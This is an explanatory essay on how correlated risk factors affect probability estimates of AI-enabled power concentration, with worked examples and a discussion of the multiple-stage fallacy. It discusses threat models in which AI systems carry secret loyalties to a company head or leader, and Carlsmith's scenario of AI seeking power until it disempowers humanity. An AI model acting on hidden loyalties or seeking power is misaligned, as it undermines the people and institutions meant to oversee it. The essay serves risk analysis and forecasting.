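# Correlated risk factors in estimates of AI-enabled power concentration

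## What is being estimated and why dependence matters

AI-enabled power concentration would occur if advanced AI let a very small group control a country's or the world's important decisions without effective checks. The group might be the executives of an AI company, a head of state with a few officials, or some army officers. Rulers today need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, so each of these people has a little power to refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently capable AI could do this work instead, so a leader would no longer need to win people over.

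According to *PowerBench* (2026), which measures how readily language models help users shift power, a United Nations advisory body lists power concentration among the risks of AI, and the AI company Anthropic prohibits help with illegitimate concentrations of power. Definitions of the outcome vary, however. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a handful of people making all of the important decisions about the future. A coup in one country would count only as a step towards that. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, requires that AI lets a small group acquire power, that the group uses it to disempower a majority of people, and that the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. The definition in the first sentence above is wider, since control of one country is enough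 and need not be permanent. A stricter definition gives a lower probability because it requires more to happen.

AI of the relevant kind has no track record, so nobody can estimate the probability of AI-enabled power concentration by counting past cases. Estimators often assign probabilities to several factors that would make this outcome easier to bring about, then combine them. The result depends heavily on how they combine them.

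### The five factors

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress in which AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems act as extra researchers and help build better AI systems, which then add to the research workforce. This loop can run quickly because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, while new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

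Fast takeoff means AI going from roughly human-level to far beyond it across many fields within months or a few years, whatever the cause. A software intelligence explosion that stopped early would not be a fast takeoff, and hardware advances could also contribute to one.

A capability lead is how far one actor's best AI exceeds its rivals' best AI. The actor may be a company or a state. Its rivals may be other companies, foreign governments, or domestic institutions meant to keep it in check.

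Secrecy means that only a few people can use the strongest AI systems or know what they can do. Either condition is enough, so secrecy covers both a system that the public doesn't know exists and one that the public knows all about but only a dozen people can use.

Automated enforcement means AI and machines doing the work of soldiers, police and censors, so that rulers need fewer people willing to do it. It includes surveillance and censorship software as well as armed robots, and a state could have much of the software before it had any of the robots.

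The chance that all five factors occur together is one input to the final estimate. All five could occur in a country whose courts, elections and army still prevented power from concentrating, and power could also concentrate slowly without most of them.

### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

In an invented example, snow falls on 10 of 100 winter mornings, and the bus is late on 20 of the 100, including 7 of the snowy ones. The marginal probability of a late bus, which is its probability regardless of the weather, is 20 percent. The conditional probability of a late bus given snow, written P(late|snow), is 7 in 10, or 70 percent. The joint probability of snow and a late bus on the same morning is 7 in 100, or 7 percent.

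Two events are independent when learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. If a passenger tosses a coin at the bus stop, the bus is still late on 20 percent of the mornings when the coin lands heads. Snow and a late bus are positively dependent, because snow raises the chance of a late bus from 20 percent to 70 percent. Snow and cycling are negatively dependent if snow makes cycling less likely. For example, if a neighbor cycles to work on 40 of every 100 mornings but on only one of the 10 snowy ones, snow lowers the chance of cycling from 40 percent to 10 percent.

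The order of the terms in a conditional probability matters. Given snow, the bus is late 70 percent of the time, but given a late bus, the chance of snow is only 7 in 20, or 35 percent. Two events can also be dependent without either causing the other. If snow also holds up the newspaper, a late bus is a sign that the newspaper will be late too, although neither delays the other. Snow is their common cause, an event that raises the chance of several others, so that they tend to occur together.

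The future will happen only once, so we can't find the probability of a future event by counting how often it occurs. The probability instead expresses how strongly someone expects the event, given what they know. Durham University's *Conditional probability and independence* gives the usual interpretation of P(A|B) as the probability one would assign to A after observing B. This suggests a way to look for links among the five factors. Suppose a trustworthy source reveals that one company has pulled far ahead of all its rivals. An estimator who would then think secrecy more likely is treating a large lead and secrecy as positively dependent, and should be able to explain why.

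### The chain rule

The joint probability of three events follows from the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The chain rule holds whether or not the events are independent, because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(B|A) equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), so multiplying it by P(A) gives P(A and B). Treating "A and B" as a single event and repeating the step with C gives P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B). For five factors, the product has five terms, the last conditional on the other four. The factors can be taken in any order without changing the answer, so an estimator can start with the one that is easiest to judge.

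Tsun's *Independence* introduces the chain rule by calculating the chance that the top three cards of a shuffled deck are all hearts. Each card alone has a 25 percent chance of being a heart, and multiplying those three marginal probabilities gives about 1.6 percent. That is too high, because each heart drawn makes the next less likely. After the first heart, 12 hearts remain among 51 cards, and after the second, 11 among 50. The chain rule therefore gives 13/52 × 12/51 × 11/50, or about 1.3 percent.

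If the events are independent, P(B|A) equals P(B) and P(C|A and B) equals P(C), so the chain rule reduces to a product of marginals. Anyone who multiplies marginals to get the joint probability is therefore assuming independence, even if they don't mean to.

The independence assumption has done damage in court. A British jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons after a medical witness took an estimate of the chance of one cot death in a family like Clark's, roughly 1 in 8,500, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) called the calculation invalid. Squaring works only if cot deaths occur independently within a family, and unknown genetic or environmental factors may well make a second death much more likely after a first. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003. The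 mathematics magazine Plus later put the chance of a first death at 1 in 1,303 and of a second, given the first, at around 1 in 100, which multiply to about 1 in 130,000. Squaring 1 in 1,303 would give about 1 in 1.7 million, so allowing for dependence accounts for a factor of 13 in the gap between the two results, and the different first-death figures account for the rest.

### Five factors at 30 percent each

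The same point applies to power concentration. In this example, which uses invented numbers only to illustrate the method, each of the five factors has a marginal probability of 30 percent. If they are independent, the chance that all five occur is 0.3^5, or 0.24 percent, about 1 in 400.

If the five factors keep their marginal probabilities but are not assumed to be independent, their joint probability can range from zero to 30 percent. It cannot exceed 30 percent because all five factors cannot occur together more often than any one of them occurs. It reaches 30 percent if the factors always occur together. It is zero if, for example, a software intelligence explosion occurs in 30 of 100 equally likely futures and automated enforcement occurs in a different 30, which leaves both marginals unchanged.

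The joint probability of n events is at most the smallest marginal and at least the sum of the marginals minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. Five marginals of 30 percent sum to 1.5, and 1.5 − 4 is negative, so the lower bound is zero. Marginals of 90 percent would have been more informative. They sum to 4.5, so the joint probability would have to lie between 50 and 90 percent. Marginals of 30 percent settle very little, because they allow any joint probability from zero to 30 percent, and the upper bound is more than 120 times the result of the independent calculation.

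Credit-rating agencies faced this problem before the financial crisis of 2008. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) illustrates it with two bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and a claim that fails only if both default. The claim has a 1 percent chance of failing if the defaults are uncorrelated and a 10 percent chance if they are perfectly correlated, even though each bond is equally risky in both cases. Defaults can be correlated because a severe downturn hits many borrowers in the same year. The agencies didn't need to estimate correlation when they rated bonds one by one, but they did when they rated claims on pools of debt, and small errors in their inputs could turn into large errors in the ratings. In 2007 Moody's downgraded 14 percent of the claims on pools of asset-backed debt that it had initially rated AAA. Misjudged correlation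 was only part of the problem, according to the paper, because the estimates of individual default risk were also unreliable.

Positive dependence raises both the chance that all the events happen and the chance that none do. The table shows three versions of the invented example, all with the same five marginal probabilities of 30 percent.

| Number of factors that occur | Independent | Always together | Spread as evenly as possible |
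|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 70% | 0% |
| One | 36.0% | 0% | 50% |
| Two | 30.9% | 0% | 50% |
| Three | 13.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Four | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| All five | 0.2% | 30% | 0% |
| Expected number | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The expected number of factors, or the average over possible futures, is 1.5 in every column because it is the sum of the marginals. Dependence changes how the factors are distributed across futures, but not their average number. Meyer (2013), in lecture slides for an MIT mathematics course, illustrates this with diners around a revolving tray that holds one dish for each of them. After a random spin, either everyone gets their original dish back or nobody does. With ten diners, all ten get their own dish back on one spin in ten, so the average is one diner per spin. The average would still be one if each diner had an independent one-in-ten chance.

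Whether positive dependence raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on how many of the factors are needed to create the danger. If all five are needed, positive dependence raises the risk because it makes them more likely to occur together. If any one is enough, it lowers the risk, since the chance of at least one factor falls from 83 percent under independence to 30 percent when they always coincide.

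Real factors are unlikely to be at either extreme. The literature on power concentration mostly addresses the direction of the dependence. Forethought, for instance, argues that three drivers of AI-enabled coups (AI openly loyal to a leader, AI secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to powerful AI) reinforce one another, which makes the risk higher than if they were independent. This kind of argument rules out the independent column but doesn't establish how much higher the risk is. In the invented example, the risk could still be anywhere from just above 0.24 percent to 30 percent.

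To produce a usable number, the estimator first defines the outcome precisely enough that two people looking at the same future would agree on whether it had happened, then chooses factors that are relevant to it and do not merely repeat one another. The next step is to judge how likely each factor is given the ones already assumed, considering reasons to raise the figure and reasons to lower it. This step is slow, but the calculation that follows is quick. Finally, the estimator changes the conditional probabilities one at a time to see which ones most affect the result.

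## Defining the outcome and choosing the factors

Power concentration can mean a coup in any country, the loss of effective checks on government in the country that leads in AI, or a few people deciding the future of the world. These events have different probabilities, so an estimate means little unless the estimator says which event it covers.

A coup somewhere is the most likely of the three, because a coup in any country counts. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson sees a very large risk of an executive coup in countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders have already taken half or more of the steps. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the remaining checks on their own power. But Davidson adds that in China this might only entrench the existing system. If the outcome requires a group to gain control it didn't have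 before, a ruler who merely becomes harder to remove may not count.

Forethought argues that a coup in the country at the frontier of AI, currently the United States, could lead to control of the world. 80,000 Hours is more cautious, since no institution today makes all the important decisions and a long path might remain after a successful coup. In his AXRP interview, Davidson gives a reason to treat world domination as more likely given a coup in the United States than without one. Without a coup, many powerful groups in the United States would favor trade and democracy abroad, and American companies would compete to sell AI to foreigners, which would keep prices down. A dictator could make every company charge the same extortionate price and could run foreign policy alone. Even after a coup, world domination would still depend on how far ahead American AI was.

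Power could also concentrate without a coup. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar imagines an America that still holds elections, but where biased AI systems run by technology companies help choose the candidates, voters reward whoever promises the best handouts, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. A forecast that counts only coups would exclude this outcome. Hadshar also describes milder versions in which a fairly broad set of organizations holds power, so the estimator has to decide how many people still count as a very small group.

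The definition also needs a way to date the outcome. A military coup usually happens on a particular day, but Davidson points out that nobody can say exactly when Venezuela stopped being a democracy. An estimator could set the date with a test, such as whether a court ruling against the leader still changes what the government does.

### Published probabilities

Davidson gave one of the estimates below on AXRP and two more on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in a July 2025 episode transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson*. The Metaculus forecasts are from the forum post *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025), which collected them on October 8, 2025. The last row is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey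 of AI experts and other forecasters.

| Event | Period | Forecaster | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup in the United States | Not stated | Davidson (AXRP) | About 10% |
| AI-enabled coup in the United States | 30 years | Davidson (Future of Life Institute) | About 10% |
| The same risk from political trends alone, ignoring AI | 30 years | Davidson (Future of Life Institute) | Maybe around 2% |
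| The United States is no longer a democracy | By 2030 | Metaculus | 25% |
| Donald Trump is in power beyond 2028 | After 2028 | Metaculus | 3% |
| Two more of today's eight largest democracies turn authoritarian, if AI progress is rapid | By 2040 | Median expert | About 25% |

The two Metaculus forecasts are for the same country at around the same time, yet one is eight times the other. A country can stop qualifying as a democracy without its president staying past the end of the term. According to the forum post, many of these questions have imperfect criteria for deciding what happened. The 25 percent figure is hard to reconcile with Davidson's 2 percent, which covers a much longer period. Part of this gap may be real disagreement about American politics, but much of it probably comes from the difference between a coup and a fall below some standard of democracy.

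The survey result is conditional on rapid AI progress. Without that condition, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two. An expert who considers two the most reasonable forecast can still see a substantial chance of four, so these results don't show that rapid progress adds 25 percentage points to that chance.

### The time horizon

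A short time horizon can turn a factor that merely helps into one that is close to necessary. When the Future of Life Institute's interviewer asked about the next five years, Davidson gave no number but said there was some risk, though only because automated AI research might cause an intelligence explosion. In Davidson's scenario, AI takes over AI research within three years, a few people control superintelligent AI a year later, and democratic backsliding, political capture or an army of robot soldiers follows a year after that. Nearly everything has to happen quickly to fit within five years. Over 30 years, AI could become just as powerful without an explosion.

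A probability for one period can't simply be scaled to another, because the risk may vary from year to year. If it were constant, a 10 percent risk over 30 years would be about 0.35 percent a year, or 1.7 percent over five years. Davidson's reasoning suggests that the risk would be greatest soon after AI takes over AI research, whenever that happens.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey shows how the time horizon affects estimates for a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. If progress is slow, the estimates are 0.08, 1 and 2 percent. The estimate under rapid progress is about 12 times the estimate under slow progress for 2030 and 5 times for 2050 and 2100, so the speed of AI progress makes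 the largest proportional difference when the deadline is close.

A usable definition specifies the country, the group, the test for control and the date. One example is "By the end of 2045, no more than 20 people control the important decisions of the US government, and no court, legislature, election or army can overrule or remove them."

### Published ways of breaking up the risk

Forethought's three factors (open loyalty to a leader, secret loyalty and exclusive access) all require much more advanced AI than existed in April 2025, when its report on coups came out. Advanced AI is therefore a common cause of all three. The two kinds of loyalty also depend on governments and armies using AI in important roles.

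The report then describes how one factor can bring about another. A company head whose AI workforce is openly loyal could use it to build secret loyalties into later systems. A head of state with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser could ask it how to get the army to adopt loyal AI. Secret loyalty can also create exclusive access, if the systems give one person their full capabilities and everyone else less. Because of these interactions, Forethought estimates a higher risk than it would if the factors were independent.

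An invented example shows what this conclusion requires. Exclusive access has a 30 percent chance, and secret loyalties have a 40 percent chance if exclusive access occurs and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. The chance of both is 12 percent, but an estimator who gave secret loyalties a flat 10 percent would get only 3 percent. The chance of at least one is 37 percent either way, because the interaction changes the chance of secret loyalties only when exclusive access has already occurred. The interaction therefore raises the risk of a coup only if the two factors together are more dangerous than exclusive access alone. They probably are, since a person with brilliant AI advisers still needs some way to control armed force.

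80,000 Hours groups the drivers of extreme power concentration into power grabs, economic forces and epistemic interference (eroding people's ability to understand what is happening and coordinate against it). Seizing a government or a leading company makes it easier to gather wealth and control information. Wealth buys political influence, and a confused public is less able to resist a power grab or a concentration of wealth. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which of the three matters most. The 80,000 Hours guide suggests that epistemic interference probably wouldn't lead to extreme concentration by itself, so an estimator shouldn't treat it as sufficient.

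How an estimator combines the parts depends on whether they are requirements, routes to the outcome, or factors that make it easier. The Stead and Hobbs definition has three requirements: acquiring power, disempowering the majority and entrenching the result. All of them must happen, so the chain rule applies. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson listed routes: a military coup, a group building its own armed force, and an elected leader dismantling the checks on their power. Any one of these is enough, so an estimator adds their probabilities and subtracts the overlap. Forethought's three factors make a coup easier but are mostly neither requirements nor complete routes, so the estimator has to judge how likely a coup is under each combination of factors.

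### Checking Davidson's 10 percent

The AXRP interviewer asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States. Before explaining his estimate, Davidson said 10 percent, called the number "very made up" and put the chance of AI itself taking over at about the same level.

Davidson considered some steps fairly likely. Very few companies would build superintelligent AI. The government could take a lot of control over it, but otherwise power would stay with company heads who face few effective checks, and they would probably use AI to increase their own influence at least a little. Other steps seemed less likely. An executive would have to do something egregious, such as ordering secret loyalties, before anyone put safeguards in place. The plan would also have to work, so the loyalties would have to reach military systems and the AI would have to actually be loyal. Davidson suggested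 two steps of 40 percent each, giving a total of roughly 10 percent, but then thought that the total should perhaps be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the executive branch, and perhaps the two should be added.

Two steps of 40 percent each multiply to 16 percent. For the total to be 10 percent, the likely steps must have a joint probability of about 63 percent. If there are three of them, each needs a conditional probability of about 85 percent, which fits the description "fairly likely". The arithmetic works if the second 40 percent is the chance of success given that someone tries. If it is instead the chance that such a plan would work in general, it is probably too low, because people are more likely to attempt a coup that looks likely to succeed. Raising that step to 60 percent would raise the total from 10 to 15 percent.

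The second thought could matter more, because the less likely steps mainly describe a coup by a company, and Davidson gave no separate figure for a coup by the executive branch. If that also had a 10 percent chance, the total would be 20 percent if the two kinds of coup never succeeded in the same future, 19 percent if they were independent, and 10 percent if they always succeeded together.

Davidson named the 10 percent figure before describing the steps, so it isn't a calculated result. The matching figure from the Future of Life Institute's podcast is also Davidson's guess, and therefore not independent support. Both are best read as one informed researcher's view that the risk is serious but well below 50 percent.

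### Necessary and helpful factors

A factor is necessary if the outcome can't happen without it, and helpful if it only makes the outcome more likely. Treating a helpful factor as necessary leaves out every future in which power concentrates without it. The full probability of an outcome O, given a factor F, is:

P(O) = P(O|F) × P(F) + P(O|not F) × P(not F)

In a hypothetical example, the chance of a large capability lead is 30 percent. The chance of power concentration is 20 percent with the lead and 5 percent without it. The total chance of power concentration is then 9.5 percent, with 6 percent from cases where the lead occurs and 3.5 percent from cases where it doesn't. An estimator who treated the lead as necessary would report only the 6 percent and miss more than a third of the risk.

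Forethought's report finds the risk significantly higher if only one project is developing frontier AI, but still serious if several companies are equally capable. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, takes a similar view of power concentration more broadly. It identifies the main driver as the automation of labor, which removes people's leverage, and treats a decisive lead from runaway AI research as something that amplifies this but isn't required.

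Automated enforcement is harder to classify because its necessity depends on how much automation the factor is defined to include. Replacing most soldiers with machines isn't necessary for a coup. 80,000 Hours cites successful coups, all without AI, by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey and 10 in Ghana. Such small forces can win if the rest of the army stands aside. Davidson told AXRP that secret loyalty in a tenth of military AI systems might be enough if the rest did nothing during a crisis. A factor defined as "machines do most police and military work" would therefore exclude many coups. That much automation might be closer to necessary for keeping power afterwards against a hostile population.

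### Factors that overlap by definition

A software intelligence explosion that takes AI far beyond human level within a year is also a fast takeoff. The two factors aren't identical, but many futures with one also have the other. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 30 percent chance and that 80 percent of software intelligence explosions lead to a fast takeoff. The chance of both is then 24 percent. Multiplying the two 30 percent chances gives only 9 percent, because it ignores that a software intelligence explosion makes a fast takeoff much more likely.

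The chain rule handles overlap correctly if the estimator notices it and uses the conditional probability of 80 percent. It is often simpler to merge the factors and estimate how likely AI is to go from roughly human level to far beyond it within, say, two years. An estimator who needs to know the cause of that jump can then estimate how often software alone would cause it.

Overlap between two factors differs from a causal link between them. In the earlier 80,000 Hours interview, the interviewer named one project being far ahead as a risk factor, and Davidson added the speed of takeoff, saying that a fast takeoff could widen the leader's advantage. Evidence could weaken that causal link, for instance by showing that rivals copy new methods within weeks. But a self-improving AI racing past human level is by definition a case of AI racing past human level, so that overlap does not depend on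 evidence.

Capability lead and secrecy can also overlap. If one AI company has a much better model than another, it has a lead whether or not it keeps the model secret. But a parliament builds no AI of its own, so a company can create a lead over it by withholding its best model. An estimator can avoid counting this twice by measuring the lead only against rival developers and counting access within the country under the secrecy factor.

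The same problem arises in Stead and Hobbs's framework. A capability lead helps a group acquire power, and a self-reinforcing lead is also one way the group could entrench that power. Anyone who assigned separate low probabilities to acquiring power and entrenching it would be discounting for the same lead twice.

### The same actor at the same time

All five factors could occur without any one group able to combine them. An American company might have the best AI in 2031, a foreign government might run the most secret project, and a third country might automate its police in 2040. Every factor would count as occurring, but no group would have the power that the estimate is supposed to measure.

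Different actors also start with different factors already in place. According to Davidson on AXRP, an AI company has exclusive access to its own systems by default, but would have to hide any loyalty it built into military AI. A president could openly demand loyal military AI by claiming legal authority as commander-in-chief, but would have to intervene in AI development to get exclusive access. So secrecy about loyalties is close to necessary for a company coup but only helpful for an executive one. Using a single probability of secrecy for both would miss this difference.

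The same actor can acquire the factors at different times. Davidson notes that AI is much better at coding and research than at controlling robots, so a software lead could arrive years before the machines needed for enforcement. A one-year lead would then end before those machines were available, unless the leader could prolong it. Forethought suggests ways to do so, including buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their projects.

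It helps to specify the actor and the period in each factor. An estimator can ask whether the leading group will control automated enforcement before its lead ends, rather than whether automated enforcement will exist. The two probabilities may differ widely. To use invented numbers, automated enforcement might have a 60 percent chance of existing somewhere by 2045, but only a 20 percent chance of being under the leading group's control in time. An estimator would use the 20 percent figure in the chain rule.

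## When multiplying stages misleads

The chain rule gives a correct answer only if the conditional probabilities are correct. Some critics think people tend to underestimate them, so that splitting an event into stages makes it look less likely than it is. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of AI, named this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6 percent. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four and still had to collect enough delegates and win the party convention. At 50 percent each, those two stages would have given him a 25 percent chance of the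 nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. Yudkowsky thought this implied something like 90 percent for the delegates and 80 percent for the convention.

Trump's success doesn't prove that 2 percent was too low, since unlikely things sometimes happen, but Silver himself concluded that it was. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a discussion thread on MetaFilter, quotes his view that 10 or 15 percent would have been appropriate, and that a model or more rigorous thinking might have led to such an estimate. Six equal stages multiply to 10 percent if each has a 68 percent chance, and to 15 percent if each has 73 percent. An error of about 20 percentage points per stage, which is easy to make and hard to notice, was therefore enough to make the total six to ten times too low.

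### Yudkowsky's three errors

Yudkowsky thinks the most important error is multiplying marginal probabilities where the chain rule requires conditional ones. He suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. But a Trump who reached that stage would already have won a string of contests, making him a much stronger candidate than Silver had believed in August. Even people who know they should condition on the earlier stages may not do it enough, because they change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one.

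People are also reluctant to give high probabilities, especially if they have read about overconfidence. This matters more as the number of stages grows. If an event has a 90 percent chance of happening and depends on 24 stages, the probability of each stage must average about 99.6 percent. An estimator who won't go above 95 percent for any stage will get at most 29 percent for the event. A skeptic who wants a lower answer can get one by adding more stages.

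Finally, people treat a helpful stage as necessary. Yudkowsky didn't think this had much effect on Silver's forecast. Unlike the other errors, this one can remain even if every conditional probability is correct.

### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky gave one other example, a blog post in which Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky called the post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

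Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that the numbers were already conditional. For example, the chance that the cryonics organization would go out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed. Kaufman also knew of no other path to revival likely enough to matter. The estimate assumed that revival would mean scanning the brain and simulating it, and Kaufman put the chance of reviving the body below 0.1 percent because the chemicals that protect it during freezing are so toxic. Kaufman wasn't looking for a low answer either, having chosen a threshold in advance and planned to sign up if the estimate exceeded it.

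Kaufman partly conceded the other points. The first version of the estimate had so many catch-all categories that the chance of failure for "other" reasons came to 75 percent, which a later version corrected. Kaufman also agreed that it's hard to account for a surprise before it happens, and called this a reason to trust such estimates less. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how this difficulty could affect the cryonics estimate. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 percent chance that someone would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If that did happen, it would likely be because cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make most of the later risks smaller. Kaufman had conditioned on each earlier step going well, but may not have considered what would explain that success.

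Kaufman still thinks the method is good. Businesses use it to predict how many people will complete every step of becoming a customer, and Kaufman says it works much better than guessing the overall rate. But businesses can usually measure how many people get past each step, which nobody can do for power concentration. The method's success in business is therefore little evidence that it works when every number is a judgment.

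### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is a better test case. It estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. That outcome is different from power concentration, and the paper explicitly leaves out futures in which AI gives power to the wrong people. But it sets out a chain of premises and gives each a probability conditional on all the earlier ones, as a careful estimator of power concentration would.

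Carlsmith later published a second set of figures in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. These are medians from a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

| Premise, given all those above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 80% |
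| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
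| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's premises are conditional, so the estimate does not assume they are independent. The question is whether the later figures reflect the earlier premises enough. They clearly reflect them to some extent, since Carlsmith writes that damaging failures become much more likely once there are strong incentives to build the systems and safe versions are hard to make.

The 40 percent for disempowerment is more debatable. By that stage, AI would have caused more than $1 trillion of damage, probably after smaller accidents that should have served as warnings. Governments and companies would have handled AI badly, and whatever caused this may persist. Carlsmith agrees that the situation would look dire but thinks the world might still respond effectively. Someone who expected the failures to continue might choose 80 percent, which would double the total.

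Carlsmith's first total was about 5 percent, plus perhaps a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't fit all the premises. By May 2022 it had risen to more than 10 percent. Small changes can produce a rise that large. For example, raising the first five probabilities to 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46 percent would bring the total to 10 percent without increasing any of the five by more than 11 percentage points. Carlsmith also tried low and high values for the premises and got totals from about 0.1 percent to about 40 percent.

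### Whether the number of stages was the problem

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and included a version of the argument with only three premises. He gave these probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. This is only weak evidence that the number of stages made no difference, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in six stages and had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

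A better comparison is with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who gave the same three premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. These multiply to 77 percent, which he suspected was still slightly too low because of the fallacy. But two people used the same three premises and got 5 percent and 77 percent, so most of their disagreement must be about AI and how people will respond to it.

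Carlsmith and Soares also disagree about how to divide up the argument. Carlsmith thinks that some events do require several unlikely things, such as being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. Refusing to multiply in that case would give a much worse estimate. Soares accepts that such events exist but thinks survival has requirements of its own, so an estimator who lists everything that must go wrong for a catastrophe should also list everything that must go right to avoid one. Carlsmith found this helpful, but replied that the requirements for survival might not be strict. For instance, a research community that wasn't very competent could still make AI safe if the problem turned out to be easy.

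Carlsmith accepts that the product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. In the forum thread *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith doubted that such cases made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, an estimate of 5 percent would become 10 percent.

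The superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1 percent, five times the product of their medians for the six premises. This gap doesn't show that anyone committed the fallacy by conditioning badly on earlier premises, because it could come from the way their answers were combined. Medians can produce such a gap even when everyone multiplies correctly. Suppose three people estimate two stages. One gives 10 and 90 percent, another gives 90 and 10 percent, and the last gives 10 percent to both. The median for each stage is 10 percent, so the medians multiply to 1 percent. But the individual totals are 9, 9 and 1 percent, with a median of 9 percent.

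Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's earlier reviewers, does seem to have corrected for the fallacy. Kokotajlo raised it as a concern in the review and gave an overall estimate of 65 percent, though Kokotajlo's figures for the six premises multiply to 44 percent. Catastrophes that don't fit the premises could also account for some of the difference.

### Correlations among Carlsmith's reviewers

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked, asked a range of people to review the report, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their estimates. A later forum post used these estimates to argue that people underestimate how closely the stages of an argument depend on one another. It found that in 13 of the 15 possible pairs of the six stages, reviewers who gave a higher figure at one stage also tended to give a higher figure at the other. If each correlation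 were equally likely to be positive or negative, and all were independent, the chance of at least 13 positive ones would be only 0.4 percent.

However, the correlations aren't independent, as the post acknowledges. Each stage appears in five of the pairs, so an unusual set of answers at one stage can affect five results. Correlations also constrain one another. If estimates for stages A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do those for B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. Finding 13 positive correlations out of 15 is therefore much weaker evidence than getting 13 heads in 15 coin tosses.

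The result also depends heavily on Soares, who gave three figures instead of six. To fill the gaps, the post's author split one 95 percent estimate into two equal stages of about 97.5 percent and the other into three of about 98.3 percent. This put Soares far above most reviewers at five stages, which raised the correlations. Without Soares, the same calculation gives 10 positive correlations out of 15. Chance would produce at least that many about 15 percent of the time, even if the correlations were independent.

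More reviewers wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that correlation between people's opinions differs from correlation between events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two events a 20 percent chance, another gives each an 80 percent chance, and both consider the events independent. Their estimates for the two events are perfectly correlated, yet neither has made a mistake about dependence. The reviewers' figures were also supposed to be conditional already, and a pattern across reviewers can't show that any one of them updated too little.

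The disagreement matters to someone who can't tell which forecaster is right. Giving the forecasters equal weight makes each event 50 percent likely (the average of 20 and 80 percent) and both together 34 percent likely (the average of 4 and 64 percent). If the events were independent, the chance of both would be 25 percent. The chance is higher because, if the first event happens, the forecaster who gave the higher probabilities is probably the better guide, which makes the second event more likely. An estimator who combines several people's figures should therefore multiply each person's stages before averaging, though this doesn't correct mistakes they all share.

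### Errors in the opposite direction

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a risk model conjunctive if the outcome requires several conditions to all hold, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. Multiplying stages gives a conjunctive model, and errors in it tend to make the outcome look too unlikely. A disjunctive model can make the outcome look too likely for much the same reason. One forum writer calls this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy.

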